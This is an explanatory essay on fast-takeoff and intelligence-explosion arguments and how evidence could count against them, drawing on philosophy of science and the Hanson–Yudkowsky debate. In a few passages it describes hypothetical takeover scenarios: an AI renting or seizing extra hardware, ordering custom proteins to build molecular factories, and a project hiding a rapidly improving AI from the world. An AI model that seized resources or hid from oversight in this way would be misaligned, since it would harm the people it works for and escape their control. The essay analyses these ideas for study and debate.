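# What observations could count against fast-takeoff arguments about AI

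## What fast-takeoff arguments claim

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so progress keeps speeding up. People who argue for a fast takeoff hold that this process would take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, months or at most a few years. AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work is usually called superintelligence. The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from the 1960s, and its defenders and critics still disagree about what evidence could bear on it, partly because several claims that imply different predictions go by the same name.

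### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

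Good's machine has to beat the cleverest person at everything, which is a very high standard. He also did not say in this passage whether the explosion would take a week or a century.

The philosopher David Chalmers later put the reasoning into explicit steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He defined "AI" as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++. If every system in the series can build a successor that exceeds it by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeds its maker, the series eventually reaches AI++.

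Whether the series continues depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which states that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers also described a case in which the gains shrink, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. In that case, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

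### The premises

Restated for AI research as people now discuss it, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems reach some stated level of ability at AI research.
2. Systems with that ability raise the rate of AI progress.
3. The gain in research ability outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. No other input, such as computing power for experiments, holds the process back.
5. The process runs on until AI is far beyond human level.

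Each of these can fail even if the ones before it hold. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a scenario in which engineers can build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it has little effect. The easy discoveries have already been made, millions of such AIs accomplish only slightly more than one, and hiring humans is cheaper. Mathematically, an AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself gets back log(w), and reinvesting that gives log(w + log(w)), which is barely more. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so they have effectively stopped growing by the third round.

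Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared three possible outcomes for AI to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is below one, the reaction dies out, which corresponds to what he called an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above one, the reaction grows steadily, which corresponds to an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. If k is well above one, the reaction explodes, which corresponds to an intelligence explosion.

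He said he offered the uranium pile as an illustration, not an argument by analogy. It shows how speed can vary, which the five premises leave open. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, as fission products break down. Without this delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. For AI, speed similarly depends on how long a gain takes to produce new research capacity. An AI that rewrites its own software might benefit almost at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait for it to be built.

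So anyone arguing for a *fast* takeoff must add a claim about time. Chalmers did this by assuming that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. An older argument, which he called the speed explosion, relies only on improvements in hardware speed. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it.

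The end point also needs its own defence. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of the argument, calls it the singularity hypothesis (Thorstad 2024) and describes its conclusion as AI "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than its makers. If the acceleration stopped slightly above human level, the first three premises would hold, but AI would fall well short of that conclusion.

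### Three versions

The most dramatic version, a jump by one system, comes from Yudkowsky's blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008). Yudkowsky compared an investor who collects a fixed return on a bond with one who uses the returns to buy more bonds. The first investor's gains grow linearly, y = mt. The second investor's wealth grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt). He thought human researchers improving computers were more like the first investor, because the improvements do not go back into the researchers' brains. An AI improving its own algorithms would be more like the second, because its improvements would help it make further ones. He expected this process either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", his term for an extremely rapid rise. He considered anything in between unlikely, because it would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly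 the right strength.

He said the trigger would be the ability to do AI theory the way human researchers do. The AI would have to be able to rewrite a standard AI textbook, not just edit its own source code. He also described sudden gains that could happen without self-improvement, such as if an AI rented or seized a great deal of extra hardware. He observed that hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

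People usually summarise this version as a takeoff in days or weeks, though the post gives no such figure, and Yudkowsky said there that he did not believe anyone could predict the trajectory quantitatively. The summary fits the scenario he gave in 2013, in which an AI improves its software, orders custom proteins from laboratories with a 72-hour turnaround, and uses them to build molecular factories. This version differs from the others in that a single system gets far ahead of everyone else, and the wider economy need not have boomed beforehand.

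**A software loop on fixed hardware.** In 2025, researchers at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, worked out a more gradual version of the argument, in which AI systems do research on algorithms. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who then find further improvements. This process does not depend on a single system or a sudden insight. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a population of digital researchers that doubles repeatedly until it approaches some other limit. The loop speeds up only if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. Economists of AI call the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research input the returns parameter, r.

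According to 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in March 2025 that AI would most likely make three years' worth of progress in one year, and possibly as much as ten years' worth. This forecast is far milder than FOOM. It describes the pace of progress, so how far beyond human level AI would get depends on where it starts and how much progress three ordinary years would have brought.

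This version also explains how a smooth rise in automation could produce a late surge. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a case in which AI does 1% of the work of building the next AI, then 2%, 5% and 50%, and finally all of it. If AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes twice as fast at 50% automation and ten times as fast at 90%. At 100%, human work no longer limits the speed, so something else must. In this model, we should expect a modest speed-up at partial automation whether or not an explosion is coming.

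**Fast, continuous growth across the economy.** In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, expected a continuous acceleration across the economy rather than a breakthrough within a small group. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself. He therefore expected that before anyone built an incredibly powerful AI, somebody would have built a very powerful one that had already transformed the world. He thought AI able to produce growth of 50% a year would probably come years before AI able to produce 100%, rather than months or decades before.

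Christiano called this a "slow takeoff", which he defined as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which is not slow in the ordinary sense. The name has caused confusion, and the blog post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes two ideas that the word conflates: speed, which is how quickly capabilities rise, and continuity, which is whether they rise without unexpected jumps. A rise can be both fast and continuous. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about continuity, and about whether the gains start in one place or everywhere.

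### Bostrom's categories and other clocks

The best-known classification of takeoffs, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses only the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also defined a "crossover" point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself.

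Only the jump by one system is clearly fast by Bostrom's standard. The software loop is moderate, and so is Christiano's "slow" takeoff if reaching superintelligence takes years. The wider usage of "fast takeoff" includes anything up to a few years, so it covers Bostrom's fast category and the quicker part of his moderate one. Evidence against a takeoff in days would therefore not count against most of what people now defend as fast takeoff.

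People also measure takeoff from different starting points. Davidson has measured it as the time from AI that could do 20% of jobs to AI that could do all of them, a period that begins well before AI reaches human level. The same takeoff could last several years by that measure and only a few months by Bostrom's, so one person could call it slow and another call it fast without disagreeing about any fact.

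### When a missing explosion would count

All these arguments are conditional claims about what would follow if AI reached a certain ability. A year without an explosion is therefore evidence against a version only if AI had already reached the ability that version requires. The required abilities differ considerably. Good required superiority to every human at every intellectual task, Yudkowsky required competence at AI theory, and the software loop requires AI that can take over the work of AI research. An announcement that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived does not by itself show that any of these conditions has been met, because definitions of AGI vary and many do not mention research.

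The versions also differ in how long after AI meets the condition one would have to wait to test them. A jump within days or weeks should be visible almost immediately, and a few years without rapid acceleration would count heavily against the software loop. Chalmers stipulated that "soon after" means within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable, so ten years without the predicted change would be only weak evidence against his argument. Christiano's version can be tested earlier than the others because he expects the acceleration to begin before the most powerful systems exist. If such a system appeared while the economy was still growing at its usual rate, he would be wrong about continuity, even if growth sped up afterwards.

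Chalmers added the condition "absent defeaters" to each of his premises. By a defeater he meant anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention. He recognized that if a defeater were anything that prevents an explosion, the conclusion would be close to trivial. His narrower definition still has a blurry boundary, and he conceded that resource limits might or might not count as defeaters. An explosion that failed for lack of computing power would therefore refute the argument only if the shortage counted as a breach of the premise that no other input holds the process back, rather than as a defeater.

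Yudkowsky proposed that debates first consider how fast an AI could improve if it were trying to and nobody stopped it, and leave monitoring and regulation for later. Otherwise, people can argue in a circle, dismissing concerns about intelligence explosions because regulators would prevent them, and dismissing concerns about weak regulation because explosions are impossible.

The date at which AI reaches human level, usually called the timeline, is a separate matter. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Both predictions were wrong, but they are little evidence about what happens after AI reaches the relevant ability. Chalmers, who defended the argument for an intelligence explosion, said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

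The timing of AGI and the speed of takeoff are partly linked. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky worried about computing hardware getting far ahead of AI theory, because the more unused computing power is available when someone finds the right methods, the bigger the jump. If he was right, a long delay would make a sudden takeoff somewhat more likely.

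## How to tell refining a theory from protecting it

Suppose AI systems take over most of the research at a leading AI company, and five years pass without an intelligence explosion. A defender of the argument could reply that the company had too little computing power for experiments, that the systems lacked the required ability, or that a regulator interfered. Any of these replies might be true, but they might also be excuses, and there is no obvious limit to how many more someone could produce. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for over a century, mostly with examples from physics and astronomy. Their tests apply equally to sceptics, who have their own ways of explaining away surprises.

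### What a theory forbids

The philosopher Karl Popper described in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) how the problem first struck him in Vienna in 1919. Followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain any behaviour. They could say that a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and that a man who died trying to save the child also felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the astronomers who checked in 1919 had found no shift, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.

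Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would conflict with it, and that the more a theory rules out, the better it is. He thought a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who did not know the theory would have expected something else. He also wanted people to agree in advance which observations would refute a theory. He still saw value in untestable ideas, because he thought nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths that people later made testable.

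In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper listed four ways to save a theory from an unwelcome result: add an assumption made up for the purpose, change a definition, question the experimenter's reliability, or question the theorist's competence. He admitted that none of these breaks a rule of logic, so he proposed rules of conduct instead. The theory's defenders may add an assumption if it makes the theory easier to refute than before. They may change a definition if the change is useful, but they must then test the result from the beginning as a new theory. They may not change what a word means without saying so.

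One of Popper's examples shows how hard these rules are to apply. In the 1880s, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the earth's motion on the speed of light and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects shrink in the direction they are moving, by just enough to hide the effect. Popper dismissed this as an assumption with no testable consequences. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that this was a mistake, and Popper conceded it in a later note. The hypothesis was testable, though less so than Einstein's special relativity, and Popper now used it to illustrate that assumptions can be ad hoc to different degrees.

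Popper also allowed some harmless exceptions. A physicist can attribute a single measurement to error if nobody can repeat it. A few stray observations do not refute a theory, because Popper required an effect that other people can reproduce.

### Why a failed prediction does not identify the mistake

The French physicist Pierre Duhem saw a difficulty with this before Popper wrote. He argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist never tests one hypothesis alone. For example, Newton's followers believed that light consists of tiny projectiles. This belief, together with assumptions about the forces that matter exerts on the projectiles, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light is slower in water. Something in the Newtonian system was therefore wrong, but it could have been the projectile hypothesis or one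 of the assumptions about forces. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a projectile theory that fitted Foucault's result if they had cared enough to try.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose an illness from its effects on the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel. Logic does not settle which hypothesis to drop, so Duhem left the decision to what he called good sense. Jean-Baptiste Biot spent years patching the projectile theory of light, then gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought Biot could have held out longer without contradicting himself, but that doing so would have been unreasonable. Good sense is a vague standard, and Duhem acknowledged that both camps in a long quarrel claim to have it. He added that vanity delays a decision more than anything else, because it makes physicists too lenient with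 their own system and too hard on other people's.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all of human knowledge. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he wrote that we test our statements about the world against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". People can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere, such as dismissing an observation as a hallucination or revising the laws of logic. By the same reasoning, any statement can be revised. Quine thought that in practice people prefer changes that disturb their other beliefs as little as possible and keep the whole system simple.

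The forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on all five premises of the argument, the assumption that nobody stops the process, and some way of measuring AI progress. If the explosion fails to happen on schedule, at least one of these is wrong, and people can disagree about which one without making a logical error.

### Neptune and Vulcan

When observations conflict with a theory, people sometimes keep the theory and change another assumption. In the early 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws implied if there were only seven planets and Uranus was the outermost, as astronomers had assumed. In the philosopher John Worrall's account, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and assumed instead that another planet lay beyond Uranus. Le Verrier calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position.

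Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly around the sun, and it was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) gives the discrepancy as 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier reasoned as he had before and proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Two experienced astronomers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, reported seeing it during an eclipse in 1878. According to Koberlein's *Planet That Never Was*, later observations did not agree with theirs, and some supposed sightings of Vulcan turned out to be stars. Le Verrier had died in 1877, still convinced that the planet existed. In 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity accounted for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

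Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan were about equally respectable when he made them, because each implied a planet that astronomers could look for. He arguably had a better reason to propose Vulcan, since the method had already worked for Neptune. Whether someone is refining a theory or protecting it therefore doesn't depend on whether the new assumption turns out to be true. Vulcan was an honest refinement even though it failed. It would have become a way to protect the theory if, after decades of searching, Newton's defenders had decided that the planet was too small and faint for any telescope to detect. The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2019) cites Neptune as evidence that assumptions added to save a theory can lead to discoveries, so a rule against all such assumptions would exclude too many useful ones.

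Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Everyone Went on a Wild Goose Chase* recounts that the search for Vulcan went on into the twentieth century because Mercury's motion still needed an explanation. That was a fair reason to keep looking for a while, though each failed search weakened it.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory of gravity until they had a better one, even though it didn't fully account for Mercury's orbit. Under a strict reading of Popper's rules, they should have abandoned it much earlier. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Lakatos argued that every theory faces known counterexamples from the start, so people should judge a series of theories by how it develops.

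The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out the full version of this view. A research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival theories did not, and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing.

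Lakatos used Marxism as his example of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. These bold predictions failed. Marxists explained each failure, but only after the event, and Lakatos thought that none of their explanations had led to a surprising prediction that came true.

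He also discussed a case in which people held on to a theory despite contrary evidence and were later vindicated. In the nineteenth century, William Prout's supporters held that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5, which seemed to refute them. But the refutation relied on a second theory, that the standard purification methods left a single pure substance. That theory proved wrong in the early twentieth century, when physicists discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Before then, someone who insisted that the chlorine must be impure would have sounded like they were making excuses.

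The main weakness of Lakatos's test is that it sets no deadline for judging a programme. A degenerating programme can recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. Lakatos also wrote in 1968 that nobody should eliminate a theory until a better one is available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, he probably did not mean this to cover badly degenerating programmes, since he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism without another theory of capitalism's fate. That seems right for takeoff too, since a critic does not need a theory of how AI will develop to show that forecasts of an explosion keep failing.

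### Monster-barring

Lakatos had earlier studied changes of definition in mathematics, where it is easier to see what has changed. His *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64) is a dialogue between a teacher and pupils about Leonhard Euler's claim that for any polyhedron, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One pupil describes a cube with a smaller cubic hole inside it. This solid has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

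Another pupil replies that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron. He now defines a polyhedron as a single surface, and the hollow cube has two. His opponent offers two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which form one connected surface but for which V − E + F is 3, not 2. The defender answers that in a real polyhedron exactly two faces meet at each edge. The opponent says he might as well define a polyhedron as anything for which Euler's formula holds. Lakatos called this defense monster-barring, because the defender dismisses each counterexample as a monster instead of learning from it.

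The teacher prefers to go back to the proof, which starts by removing one face of the polyhedron and stretching the rest flat. This can't be done with the hollow cube, so the proof depended on an unstated condition. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) describes the procedure as finding the "guilty lemma" that the counterexample violates and making it explicit. The improved theorem applies only to polyhedra that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. Later counterexamples require a second condition, on the shape of the faces, which the class can add in the same way.

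Both responses exclude the hollow cube, but the monster-barrer keeps the theorem's wording and redefines "polyhedron" without acknowledging the change, while the teacher admits that the theorem now covers fewer solids. The teacher's new condition comes from the proof, so it has a justification besides excluding the hollow cube, and anyone can check a new solid against it. It also excludes a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the formula gives 0, without further redefinition. Someone who responds to reports of AGI without an intelligence explosion by saying that the system was not "real" AGI has the same choice. They can stop there, or they can state which ability the argument needed and show where the reasoning relied on it.

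### Sharing out the blame

We can use probability theory to work out how much a failed prediction should count against each of the claims behind it. Let T be the claim that AI systems get better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Let A be the auxiliary assumption that limited computing power for experiments will not hold research back. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives T a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.9, and considers them independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change their view of the other. If both are true, research must speed up once AI systems take it over. Now suppose AI systems take over research and it does not speed up.

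T and A together forbid this observation, so they give it a probability of zero. Suppose every other combination gives it a probability of 0.5. The table multiplies the prior probability of each combination by the probability that combination gives to the observation. It does this twice, the second time for a person who initially gave A a probability of only 0.3.

| Combination | Prior (A at 0.9) | Prior × probability of observation | Prior (A at 0.3) | Prior × probability of observation |
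|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| T false, A true | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.41 |

The new probability of T is the share of the total that comes from the two rows in which T is true. For the first person this is 0.03 / 0.23, or about 0.13, down from 0.6. For the second it is 0.21 / 0.41, or about 0.51, so it has hardly changed. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if T is true divided by its probability if T is false, is 0.1 for the first person and 0.7 for the second. In this example the ratio always equals the prior probability that A is false.

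Anyone who doubted A before the result can therefore keep most of their confidence in T. But they cannot call A 90% likely beforehand and 30% likely afterwards. For the first person, the observation lowers the probability of A only from 90% to 78%. Neither person can still believe both T and A. Whoever still believes T must accept that a shortage of computing power holds AI research back, and so can't forecast an explosion from these premises until the shortage ends.

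The answer depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If T without A had made the observation 90% likely rather than 50%, the first person's confidence in T would have fallen to 0.21 instead of 0.13. The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, that such calculations do not establish which hypothesis people *ought* to blame. She argues that scientists solve these problems by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), thinks the standard calculation begs the question against people who believe the problem has no solution, but he offers a different Bayesian method.

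Mayo is right that the arithmetic cannot show whether A deserved a probability of 0.9 or 0.3, and a separate test of A is the best way to find out. The calculation is still useful because it makes people commit to a figure. Two people who disagree about whether the absence of an explosion matters may find that they agree about how likely T is but disagree about computing power.

### Evidence has to be able to go both ways

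If research had sped up instead, the first person's confidence in T would have risen to 0.57 / 0.77, or about 0.74, and the second person's only to 0.66. Someone who doubts A in advance loses less confidence in T if the prediction fails, but also gains less if it succeeds.

The average of the possible final beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the starting belief. The first person expected the bad result with probability 0.23 and the good one with probability 0.77, which gives an average of 0.6, the person's starting belief. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general rule that merely expecting to see some evidence should not change anyone's belief. So if seeing something would raise belief in a theory, not seeing it must lower that belief. The two changes can differ in size, as in the example, where there was a fairly small chance of a large fall (0.47)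 and a large chance of a small rise (0.14).

Yudkowsky, in a post also called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, uses the priest Friedrich Spee's 1631 account of witch trials to show what happens when people break the rule. A bad life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches supposedly tried to appear virtuous. Once she was in prison, both fear and a lack of fear counted as proof.

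Under this rule, someone who would treat a sudden leap in AI capabilities next year as support for a fast takeoff has to treat a year without one as evidence against it. That evidence may be very weak if they thought a leap next year was unlikely anyway, but it accumulates over several such years. Likewise, sceptics who treat a slow year as support for their view have to treat a fast one as evidence against it. If a fast-takeoff theory and its rival make an observation equally likely, it should not change anyone's view of which is right. This is nearly true of an ordinary year before AI can do research.

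### Five questions

When someone responds to a failed prediction by adding a condition or changing a definition, five questions help show whether they are refining the theory or protecting it.

1. Was the condition in the earlier text? If it was, pointing to it changes nothing in the theory. Chalmers named nuclear war as a possible defeater in 2010, so a war that ended AI research would not count against his argument. A condition that the reasoning needed but nobody wrote down, as in the proof of Euler's formula, is a more doubtful case. An entirely new condition may still be a good one, since Newton's theory did not mention Neptune either, but it needs more support from the other answers.

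2. Is there independent reason for it? The missing explosion cannot be the only evidence for a shortage of computing power. Records showing that researchers had to leave promising experiments undone for lack of chips would be better.

3. Does it forbid something new? If a shortage of chips was holding research back, progress should pick up when a company gets many more of them. Should it stay the same, the explanation is in trouble.

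4. What did the theory give up? Its defenders should now be forecasting an explosion in fewer circumstances, at a later date or with less confidence. If they add a condition and go on making the same forecast as before, the failure has cost them nothing.

5. Would the person making the move allow it to the other side? Popper advised anyone who had criticised a rival theory to try the same criticism on their own. A believer may decide after the fact that a system was not AGI, and a sceptic may decide after the fact that a task AI has just mastered never required intelligence. If one of them has to state the condition openly and give an independent reason for it, so does the other.

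## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and AlphaGo Zero

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated fast takeoff in a long series of blog posts. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that became the strongest Go player in the world without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate, while Hanson thought it was hardly evidence. We can compare these readings with what the two men had predicted in their posts.

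### What each man claimed in 2008

The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both men thought machine intelligence could make the world economy grow far faster, but they disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", in which a single AI became far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. Ten days later he wrote that his argument would still work if the process took two years. Hanson replied that the world might then notice the AI after a year and have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for that long.

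Yudkowsky expected a local jump because he thought intelligence depended mostly on "architecture", the basic design of a mind, and that architecture depended mostly on deep insights. He guessed that a well-designed mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time. He also thought AIs with different designs would struggle to share what they had learned, so each project's improvements would stay within it.

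Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better computer tools, and he understood what those tools would look like long before most people did. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He had made a similar argument in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in *Re: Singularity*. If half a dozen big insights were enough, Hanson wrote, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else.

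Hanson also thought that a mind's content, meaning what it knows, matters more than its architecture. He therefore admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Yudkowsky called Cyc hopeless and said he would not fear it even if a million programmers worked on it.

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If they are large and few, one team might find one, use it to find the next and get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected the insights to be small and numerous, and thought superintelligence would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

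Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreements are real, but neither man said how quickly AI should improve at any particular task in the next ten years. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about 15 years after the debate, scored both men's predictions and describes the search for clear predictions as painful.

### Curves that history could rule out

Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* proposed a way to make the dispute testable. He asked each side to write down a curve showing how much an AI's abilities would increase for a given investment of thought, computing power or better algorithms. Each side would then say what its curve implied about the past, so that historical evidence could rule some curves out. He listed human evolution, Moore's law and computer chess among the evidence people had used.

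Yudkowsky argued that if each gain in intelligence took exponentially more work than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not take ten times as long, so he thought the "intelligence fizzle" was unlikely, though he admitted that this version of the argument was "incredibly oversimplified". Hanson instead attributed human success to language, which let people pass on discoveries so that knowledge accumulated over generations. If Hanson is right, the fossil record is much weaker evidence about the returns on a better brain.

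Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky's comparison of the two investors implied that chips would improve faster still once AIs did the research. The argument is weaker if chip designers already rely on the latest chips, because the historical curve would then include some of the feedback that is supposed to cause an explosion. Yudkowsky thought designers could keep up their pace without the latest chips, but Hanson pointed out that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree.

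A chess program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more computing time to make steady gains in playing strength, whereas human players seem to make steady gains with steady amounts of extra study. In 2008, Yudkowsky attributed this difference to the fact that the chess computer Deep Blue searched the raw possibilities, while the world champion Garry Kasparov had learned the game's regularities. This explanation is plausible, but it means we can't infer anything about a future AI's growth from the chess record without knowing which kind of thinker the AI will resemble.

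The 2013 report set out a tentative method and left the curves as an open problem. Researchers have since carried out part of the plan by estimating the returns parameter, r, from data on AI software. But when AlphaGo Zero appeared, neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson compared it with a curve he had committed to in advance. They had to decide afterwards what their views implied about Go.

### What AlphaGo Zero did

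*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and the positions of the stones. A neural network assigned a probability to each possible move and estimated who would win. The network then guided a search of 1,600 simulated lines of play. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, so training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of each game. The better network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

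The first version of AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, until then the strongest program, by 89 games to 11. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

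| Version | Earlier result | Elo rating | Chips used to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | | 5,185 | 4 of Google's AI chips |

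Two further experiments bear on the 2008 debate. In the first, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games, and the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. In the second, they tested two changes to the network's design, and each added around 600 Elo points.

AlphaGo Zero's training was a feedback loop, but it was not recursive self-improvement in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion, because the network got better at Go without changing the learning method people had designed. The gains were also continuous. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round improved the program by only a small amount.

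### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky (2017) made three main points in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. First, DeepMind got a stronger Go player by discarding all the knowledge of the game that people had built up over centuries. Second, a single laboratory did this with a fairly simple system, although Hanson expected AI companies to depend on components from many others. Third, in about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky argued that if this could happen without self-improvement, rapid gains did not even need the mechanism he had emphasised in 2008.

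Yudkowsky said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because reality was "more extreme" than his own position. In his 2008 posts, he expected the main jump to come when an AI could do AI theory, which AlphaGo Zero could not do.

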